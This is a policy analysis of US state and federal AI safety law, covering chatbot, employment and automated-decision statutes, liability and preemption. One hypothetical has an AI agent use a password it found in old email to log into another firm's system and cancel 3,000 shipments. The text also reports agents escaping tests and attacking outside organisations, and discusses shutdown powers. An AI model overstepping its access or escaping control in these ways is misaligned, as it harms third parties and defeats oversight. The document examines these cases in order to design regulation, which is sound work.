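A better objection to larger penalties is that they would give companies even more reason to promise little. If breaking a promise could cost $500 million, a company's lawyers would remove every inessential promise. A legal minimum for frameworks would limit this, but the minimum would have to be clear. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That objection would carry more weight if a company could lose hundreds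 of millions of dollars by misunderstanding the law.

Liability for catastrophic harm avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on what a company has promised. The law could make developers pay for certain kinds of harm even if they had been careful, as it generally does with companies that use explosives. Developers would then have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of. However, a $65 billion judgment would deter a company with $10 billion little more than a $10 billion judgment would, so liability would work better with compulsory insurance. Insurers would have little data for setting premiums, since no AI catastrophe of this size has happened.

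Liability could also make companies less candid. An engineer who writes "this model could help someone make a virus" may be giving a future plaintiff the best evidence in the case, so the company's lawyers may tell engineers not to put such warnings in writing. California's complaint against OpenAI shows the concern is realistic, because it cites problems OpenAI itself had disclosed.

Lawmakers could reduce this effect without removing liability. California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making repairs. A similar rule could prevent plaintiffs from using a prompt incident report to prove fault, while still letting them use other evidence. The concern about candor also doesn't apply to penalties for concealment. If hiding an incident could cost a company 3 percent of its revenue and reporting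 it cost nothing, a larger penalty for hiding it would make the company more likely to report.

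## Harms from ordinary use of AI

The three frontier statutes have no rules on discrimination, chatbots that encourage self-harm, sexual deepfakes, privacy or job decisions, and they cover fraud only when it is catastrophic in scale. Other state laws cover many of these harms, but most of those laws regulate the business that uses an AI system rather than the company that trained the model.

### What other state laws cover

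Mondaq (2026) contrasts the European Union's comprehensive AI Act with the American approach, in which states pass separate laws on particular uses. There are now many such laws. In California alone, 25 major bills on privacy or AI reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2026, and he signed 22 of them, according to National Law Review (2026).

| Harm | Main state laws as of late 2026 | Who bears the duty | What remains open |
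|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm encouraged by chatbots | California's SB 243 and SB 1119; laws in Colorado, Connecticut, New York, Oregon and Washington | The company that offers the chatbot | Adults get less protection than children; a company that only supplies the model has few or no duties |
| Unfair job decisions | California's SB 947, from July 2027; Colorado's law on automated decisions; Connecticut's SB 5 | The employer | SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, promotion or pay |
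| Discrimination in loans, housing and insurance | Colorado's law on automated decisions; older civil rights laws | Mostly the business making the decision | Colorado no longer requires yearly impact assessments, and a court order blocks enforcement for now |
| Fraud | General fraud and consumer protection laws; California's rules on marking AI content | The fraudster; companies that generate content | Developers have no general duty to make models harder to use for fraud |
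| Sexual deepfakes | Laws on intimate images; SB 1119 for children's chatbots | Mainly whoever makes or shares the image | Duties on the makers of image tools vary by state |
| Loss of privacy | Comprehensive privacy laws in 20 states | The business that holds the data | The other 30 states have no such law in effect |
| Unsafe therapy or medical care | Illinois's HB 1806; California's AB 1979 | Health care providers | Newsom vetoed a California bill on AI in psychotherapy |

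Other state laws cover some harms that the frontier statutes don't, including fraud. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice with AI commits the same crime as one who imitates it himself, so prosecutors don't need a new law to charge him. California also requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that people can detect it, and this year extended that requirement to services with fewer than a million monthly users. But a swindler can still use a tool from a company that ignores the rule.

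The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to take reasonable measures against producing them, but only when the user is a child, so it wouldn't cover an adult who asked a chatbot for a fake nude picture of a neighbor.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). A general assistant such as ChatGPT could therefore qualify even if nobody markets it as a companion. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might also include ordinary website chatbots, though the law excludes bots used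 only for customer service or business operations.

Under the law, the operator (the company that offers the chatbot) must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties apply to users of any age. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

California lawmakers wanted stronger protections for children. AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm and other dangerous behavior. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* records that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he didn't want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He signed a compromise bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026.

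From 1 July 2027, SB 1119 requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. By default, a child may use the operator's chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in the child or discouraging breaks. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which includes the full list of behaviours the operator must try to prevent.

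An independent auditor must check the operator's compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Unlike the Illinois audit of frontier developers, this audit checks compliance with rules that the legislature wrote, so an operator can't pass by setting its own lax rule, such as a limit of six hours a day for children. But the public will see only a high-level summary, and operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. An earlier version of the bill required yearly audits and reporting by the Attorney General, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

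The penalties are much larger than those for frontier developers. An operator can owe $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million, 50 times the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue.

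SB 1119 probably contains a timing mistake. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content. It sets no date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement rules start. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout, and operators can keep the old protections voluntarily, but California could not require them to under SB 243.

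Other states' companion laws differ in detail. New York's 2025 law is slightly narrower than SB 243 because it defines a companion partly by whether it remembers the user's history and starts conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Oregon's SB 1546 requires break reminders for minors at least every three hours and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. According to Mondaq, Washington also has a companion law, and such laws generally require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to guard against self-harm.

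Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators will have to estimate users' ages, have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and send the Attorney General a yearly report, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### Automated firing decisions

California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive a written notice afterward. The law applies from 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

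Suppose a delivery company's software recommends firing 60 drivers for late deliveries. A manager has to check each recommendation but may use the same delivery records the software used. If those records blame a driver for a delay that a road closure caused, the manager could confirm the mistake. If the company skipped the check for all 60 drivers, the civil penalty would be $500 per driver, or $30,000 in total.

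Workers may find it hard to enforce these rules themselves, because the enacted text of SB 947 gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. GovBuddy's summary instead describes a right for workers to sue, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) identifies SB 1119 as the only bill it reviewed that created a new private right to sue. SB 947 does help the state prove its case. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system in a decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

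Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2025, partly because he considered its notice requirements too burdensome. Fisher Phillips (2026) explains that the new bill dropped notice before use and kept only notice afterward. WilmerHale reports that CalChamber, a business group, still objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". That criticism is partly right, because the law doesn't define "primarily". A company could claim that a score counted for 45 percent of a decision and a manager's opinion for 55 percent, even if nobody measured either.

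### Colorado's revised law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops both that duty and the old law's annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026).

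The replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, relies on disclosure. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services when an automated system has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable" (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026).

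A lender could follow all these steps and still use a tool that discriminates. Older civil rights laws would still apply, and the new notices may help a rejected applicant work out what happened, but Colorado has given up its main rule for preventing such discrimination.

The act also covers less than its list of decisions implies. Colorado's Department of Law said in October that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments, and most health care organizations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Under the department's reading, a state agency that used AI to cut off someone's benefits would have no duties under the act.

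Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). But the state can't enforce it yet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to stop the law, and a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion. The deadline would be 17 December, though xAI may decide not to file.

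Once enforcement begins, the penalty will be up to $20,000 per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, and until 2030 businesses will have 60 days to fix a violation, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Neither business nor consumer groups were satisfied with the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses needed at least 12 months to comply. He also objected that the state's statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was nonbinding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

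### An AI agent that damages another business

Suppose a furniture retailer runs an AI agent, built on another company's frontier model, to deal with late deliveries. The agent finds a freight company's password in an old email and uses it to log into the company's booking system. It then cancels 3,000 other customers' shipments to free up trucks, which costs the freight company $4 million.

The model's developer has nothing to report under the frontier statutes, because nobody was hurt and $4 million is far below the $1 billion threshold.

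The retailer has no duties under those statutes either, because it is only a deployer. Colorado's act doesn't apply, since the agent made no decision about anyone's job, loan or home. The chatbot laws exclude bots used only for business operations, and data breach laws don't cover canceled shipments. The freight company would have to rely on ordinary tort law, and in California the retailer couldn't argue in its defense that the AI had acted autonomously.

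The retailer might have prevented the damage if it had known more about the model. Suppose the developer's tests had found that the agent used passwords it hadn't been given in 3 of every 1,000 tasks. A retailer running 500 tasks a day could expect this once or twice a day. Knowing that, the retailer could have kept the agent out of old emails or required an employee to approve each new login.

None of the three frontier statutes requires the developer to share that result with its customers. A large developer's transparency report only has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, so the developer could reasonably leave out the result about passwords if it considered a catastrophe unlikely. Incident reports to the state wouldn't help the retailer either, because they are confidential. The retailer could ask for the test results as a condition of buying the service, but a small company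 usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms.

Colorado gives some deployers a right to this kind of information. The developer of a covered tool must tell deployers about its known limitations, its harmful or inappropriate uses, the categories of data used to train it and any material updates. A landlord who bought a tenant-screening tool would get this information, but the furniture retailer wouldn't.

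Even the landlord may learn little about the model inside the screening tool. The company that built the tool must describe the training data only "to the extent known", and it may know almost nothing about a model it pays another company to use. Colorado's act imposes duties on the frontier developer only if it intended its model for such decisions or knowingly supplied it as a component for them. Byte Back (2026) says the state's August draft extended obligations to "midstream developers", the companies between the frontier developer and the landlord, but they can pass on only what they know.

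A similar problem arises if a manager uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, in violation of the developer's terms of use. The employer probably has duties under the act because it chose to use the chatbot for hiring. The developer doesn't have to provide any documentation, because it never offered the product for that purpose. The employer must still explain the chatbot's role to the applicants it rejects, though it may not understand that role itself.

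Colorado also limits how companies can shift liability to each other. A developer isn't liable when a deployer uses its tool in a way the developer didn't intend or agree to, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that a contract can't make one company pay for another's discrimination. These rules give deployers a reason to ask questions before they buy a tool, but only about the decisions the act covers.

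### A chatbot that contributes to one death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations about suicide with ChatGPT (Tech.co, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, 2025). SB 1119 is called "Adam's Law". OpenAI trained the model and ran the chatbot, so in a similar case today one company would have the duties of both a developer and an operator.

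The duties are harder to trace when two companies are involved. Suppose a teenager in California dies in September 2027 after months of conversations with a companion app. A company with eight employees runs the app on a frontier model rented from a large developer.

The death doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It isn't a critical safety incident either, because nobody stole the model's weights and the developer didn't lose control of the model. The developer therefore doesn't have to report the death, even if it knows about the conversations.

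The app company has many more duties. Under SB 1119 it should have assessed and reduced the risk of self-harm before releasing the app. If it had decided the child was in imminent danger, it should have alerted a parent whose account was linked to the child's, or given the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Once it knows the child died because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. If a violation caused the death, the family could try to sue under the act as well as under tort law.

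However, SB 1119 doesn't require the app company to tell any state agency about the death. The company must give outsiders a way to report incidents to it, and the Attorney General must open a public complaint system by 1 January 2028. The yearly report under SB 243 counts crisis referrals, not deaths. If the family didn't come forward, the state might never learn of the case.

The developer probably isn't an operator under SB 1119, because the app company offers the chatbot to users. If so, the developer has no duty under the bill to test the model for self-harm or to share any tests it has run. Suppose the developer had found that the model gave dangerous answers in 0.1 percent of short conversations but 4 percent of very long ones. The app company could rely on a public benchmark of short conversations, as long as it explained why it ran no other tests, and miss the higher rate in long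 ones.

The app might also have suddenly become more dangerous if the developer updated the model in August and the new version was more willing to agree with users. California's SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment before a substantial modification reaches users, but it doesn't require the developer to tell the app company about the modification in advance, even if the model talks to suicidal children. Colorado requires such a notice for tools that screen tenants.

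If the person who died had been 30, SB 1119's rules for children wouldn't have protected him. SB 243's suicide protocol would still have applied, and a violation could have supported a lawsuit. Neither law would have covered a conversation with a bot used only for customer service. AB 1609 regulates customer-service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Regulating models or uses

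Supporters of use-based rules argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model that writes a polite email asking someone to click a link has no information about whether the link leads to a bank or a scam. Discrimination depends even more on context, because a lender chooses the data, the cutoff score and what happens to people just below it. A lender that raises its cutoff from 600 to 680 could shut out many more applicants from one group without any change to the model. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because harm depends on how a model is used.

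The argument for regulating deployers is strong for lending and hiring, where the deployer is usually a known business that the state can inspect and fine. It is much weaker when the user intends harm, because a terrorist who wants to make a virus won't comply with a rule on how to use a model. Some harm also happens before anyone deploys the model, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

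Those cases are the basis for model-based rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. If thieves copy a model's weights, no later rule can get the weights back. Fixing a problem at the source can also take less work. If 20,000 businesses build on one model, its developer can test for a flaw once. Otherwise, each business would have to run the same test, and most wouldn't know how.

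But a developer that has to prevent every harmful use may block many legitimate ones. It can't easily block scam emails without also blocking some honest ones. It also can't know whether a landlord will treat a score as one factor among many or reject everyone who scores below 70. **The better rule for each harm therefore depends on who can prevent it.** Developers are best placed to prevent weapons misuse and escapes during testing, and deployers are best placed to prevent unfair lending. The furniture retailer's agent and the companion app need rules for both, because the deployer controls what the system can do and the developer knows how it tends to fail.

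Other critics object that laws about catastrophes draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in 2023 that talk of hypothetical future AI distracted from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Legislators have limited time, and a company may find it cheaper to support a law about rare disasters than one that changes its daily business. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while Colorado's stricter rules on discrimination never took effect.

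The evidence for a direct trade-off is weak, though. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators might behave differently from the public, but California's haven't obviously neglected present harms. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart in 2025, and SB 813 and SB 1119 a day apart in 2026. Nobody can know what California's legislature would have passed if it had ignored frontier models. Colorado's retreat is poor evidence of distraction, because Colorado has no frontier law.

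## How the gaps could be closed, and by whom

A legislator who wants to close one of these gaps has to choose a legal tool and decide whether a state or Congress should act. California's governor has published a plan for his state. In Congress, a bipartisan bill would close several of the same gaps, but as introduced it would also stop states from adding their own duties.

### California's November recommendations

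In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside organizations. Some of the measures he asked for, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models, were in the vetoed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it two days later.

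| Recommendation | Gap it would narrow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| State standards for safety, security and transparency | Frameworks have no legal minimum | How much risk the state will accept |
| Licensed verifiers who test models and give the state unredacted findings | No outsider has to test a model | Whether enough qualified verifiers exist |
| Wider incident reporting, within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Developers can keep quiet about most incidents that injure nobody | Which near misses count, and who tells the victims |
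| Emergency shutdown orders, and proof that developers can shut models down | No official can stop a dangerous model under SB 53 | Copies that thieves or users already have |
| Limits on using AI to design AI, and disclosure of the computing it takes | SB 53 covers automated research only indirectly | What counts as AI research |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | SB 53 protects only current safety staff | Employees outside safety roles |

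The state standards would make the most difference. In the earlier example, a company with a dangerous biology result could lower its own requirement from blocking 99 percent of harmful requests to blocking 90 percent. A state minimum of 95 percent would prevent that. But someone would have to choose that number, and under the recommendations, verifiers would do much of this work when they turn the state's standards into tests. If a standard required only "adequate" safeguards, one verifier might accept 95 percent while another insisted on 99.

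The panel of outside experts that advised on the report suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. But one of the panel's ideas is to fund CalCompute, a public computing program, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could weaken the plan, because a 10 percent surcharge would add $500,000 to a $5 million audit and give companies a reason to want shorter audits. A charge based on revenue would avoid this.

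State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, such as cutting off one model's internet access instead of closing a whole service. They would also have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

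This power would depend heavily on good monitoring and reporting. OpenAI didn't link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended, so during the attack California wouldn't have known which company to order to stop. A mistaken order would also be expensive. A service that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $55 million each day it was offline, and the legislature would have to decide whether the state should reimburse any of that loss.

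None of the recommendations CalMatters lists would change the definition of catastrophic risk, raise the penalties or compensate victims. They don't cover discrimination, job loss or children's mental health either. The panel argues that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test models for other harms later. That seems plausible for chatbots that encourage self-harm, which a tester can examine directly, but less so for discrimination, which depends on how a lender or employer uses the model.

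The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. It could take effect sooner if legislators passed it as an urgency bill, which requires a two-thirds vote, or in a special session, which Newsom has suggested.

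### Choosing how to change the law

Amending a definition is the simplest change to write, but it affects every duty that uses the term. If California removed the injury requirement from "critical safety incident", developers would have to report stolen weights within 15 days, warn the authorities within 24 hours if the theft put lives at imminent risk, and explain in their frameworks how they respond to such thefts.

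A new duty can be narrower, but it needs its own deadline, exceptions and penalty. SB 53 penalizes only the failures it lists. If the legislature adopted OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during testing but did not amend the penalty section, a developer that ignored the duty would probably face no penalty under the act, unless it had also promised such monitoring in its framework.

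An agency can usually update a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to fill some gaps, but courts limit how far an agency can go. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue and the council had settled it for them. Developers could cite that case against a rule that restored the RAISE Act's original list of incidents, which legislators deliberately replaced. A rule on how much detail an incident report must contain would be much safer, because it would add detail to a duty the legislature imposed.

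California's legislature kept more control over the definition of a large developer. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but the enacted law lets officials only recommend changes.

A state can also set conditions for companies that want to sell to it. In March 2026, Governor Newsom gave California's agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors and required companies seeking state business to have policies against misuse of their technology (Fredly 2026, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*). Such conditions need no new statute, but a company can avoid them by not selling to the state. For example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue and $10 million in state contracts would lose 0.05 percent of its revenue.

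Purchasing conditions have a constitutional advantage because courts give a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but that freedom has limits. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was trying to punish them. California could probably require tests of the model it is buying, but it would have more trouble requiring tests of every model the seller uses internally.

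A state can give legal protection to developers that pass an outside assessment, as SB 813 originally would have. The main federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would protect the assessors instead. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's willful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But this immunity goes too far, because it would protect a verifier that forgot to run a required test. Capping damages instead would give verifiers more reason to be careful.

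### A drafted example: cyberattacks that people direct

A legislature could extend the definition of catastrophic risk to cyberattacks that people direct by giving cyberattacks their own item on the list:

> Carrying out a cyberattack, or giving a person expert-level assistance in carrying one out, whether or not anyone oversees the model.

The four listed crimes would still count only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The definition would now cover an attack in which criminals chose their own targets and used a model to break in, if the attack did enough damage.

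The change would also require large developers to set thresholds and safeguards for help their models give to human hackers, which OpenAI already does to some extent when it rates a model's cybersecurity risk. A developer that learned its model had contributed to a qualifying attack would have to report it. Safety employees who reported a danger of such attacks would have legal protection.

The new wording would also have some unwelcome side effects. Developers might block more requests from people trying to protect their own networks, because security teams use the same skills as criminals. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", and the legislature should add that authorized testing isn't one. The new wording would also cover an allied government's lawful cyber operation, because the act exempts only the US federal government's lawful activity.

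The case is harder if the model helps someone other than the attacker. Suppose a bank's security team uses a model to write a program that exploits a flaw in widely used software. A former employee leaks the program, and criminals use it to destroy $1.5 billion worth of data at 400 companies. The model helped the bank, so the developer could argue that the model never assisted a person "in carrying out" an attack.

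The FRONTIER Act's definition instead covers assistance "not otherwise publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). This would probably cover the leaked program, because the model helped develop it. But it might miss an attack in which the model wrote 50,000 convincing emails to steal passwords, since an email isn't obviously a weapon. A legislature worried about both cases could combine the two versions, though the result would cover even more ordinary security work.

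### Bills in other states

No other state is close to enacting a comparable law this year. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in 2025, would require large developers to publish safety protocols and hire an outside auditor every year. It hasn't passed and will lapse when the two-year session ends this month. Massachusetts hasn't enacted a frontier law either, and its formal sessions ended in July, so a substantial bill will most likely wait for the legislature that meets in January.

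Utah's HB 286 got further, clearing a House committee without dissent before it failed. According to Broadband Breakfast, it combined the usual frontier duties with a child protection plan for large developers' chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. That combination could matter when its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, reintroduces the bill, because most federal proposals would leave child safety to the states.

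More bills are likely in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Utah and Illinois suggest that frontier laws can also attract Republican votes.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress authorized.

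The administration has had little success in court so far. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace a conflicting law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. Even if the commission does have it, the theory would be hard to use against SB 53, because there is no federal statute on catastrophic AI risk for SB 53 to conflict with.

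Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

Accounts differ on whether the draft would override the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it wouldn't, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said it would move frontier safety to the federal level. Her office is the better guide to what the drafters intended. The drafters later split the draft into separate bills. Most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none of it had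 reached the House floor by mid-September.

**The FRONTIER Act.** The safety provisions became H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but is stronger than the state laws in several ways:

- The framework duties would depend partly on AI spending. A company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, so the bill would reach many well-funded start-ups that the states' $500 million test misses.
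- A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days.
- Trahan's summary lists theft of weights and loss of control as reportable incidents without requiring an injury.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

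Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could question staff and examine systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. This would fix two weaknesses of the Illinois audit, which guarantees the auditor access only to materials and lets the company see the results first.

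The verifier would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could be an easy test for a profitable model to pass. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits a year but has a 2 percent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. At $13 million per life, the expected harm is

0.02 × 100,000 × $13 million = $26 billion

The model passes the test with an average of 2,000 deaths a year, even if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk. A duty of reasonable care would require that safeguard, and Congress could add the same requirement to the test.

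The bill would do little about small or distilled models. The official in charge could raise the coverage thresholds by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them.

Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. "New" is ambiguous, and a state could argue that it covers only laws passed after the federal one, which would leave SB 53 in force. Trahan's July summary suggests otherwise, since it names the three frontier laws as the clause's targets.

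On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this clause to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Lau and colleagues report that she hasn't released the full text and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. They cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

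Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible but overriding a veto would be hard. He adds that Congress could attach AI provisions to bills it has to pass anyway. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the threat of a veto because he expects it to push Congress toward a lighter law.

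Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Dean Ball disputes that it worked this way in practice, writing in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model soon afterward and that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval.

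In September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so it doesn't displace any state law, and no government can penalize a company for leaving it.

### When a federal rule can replace a state one

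All three states let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule. California and New York allow this for incident reports, and Illinois allows it for more of its act. California can accept even a federal guidance document as the equivalent. However, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53, so the Attorney General could still seek a penalty.

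Nothing yet qualifies under these clauses. The June executive order concerns testing before release and the September accord concerns a company's internal controls, so neither would substitute for incident reporting.

These clauses give companies much of the convenience of preemption while the states keep control. If a future administration weakened a federal reporting rule, California could withdraw its designation, and the state's own deadline would apply again. Under ordinary preemption, California would have to persuade Congress to change the law. But each state decides for itself what counts as equivalent, so a company might satisfy California by following a federal rule that Illinois rejects.

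### The case against state laws

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in *1,000 AI Bills* (Lawfare, 2025) that Congress should take preemption seriously before a patchwork of state laws slows American AI. They say that conflicting rules raise costs, that a few large states end up setting AI rules for the whole country, and that a technology so important to national security is a federal responsibility.

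Online safety laws lend some support to the concern about conflicting rules. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. The frontier laws don't conflict like this. A developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies all three, and it can use much the same framework everywhere.

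The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but very few concerned frontier models, so neither number is much help in estimating what SB 53 costs.

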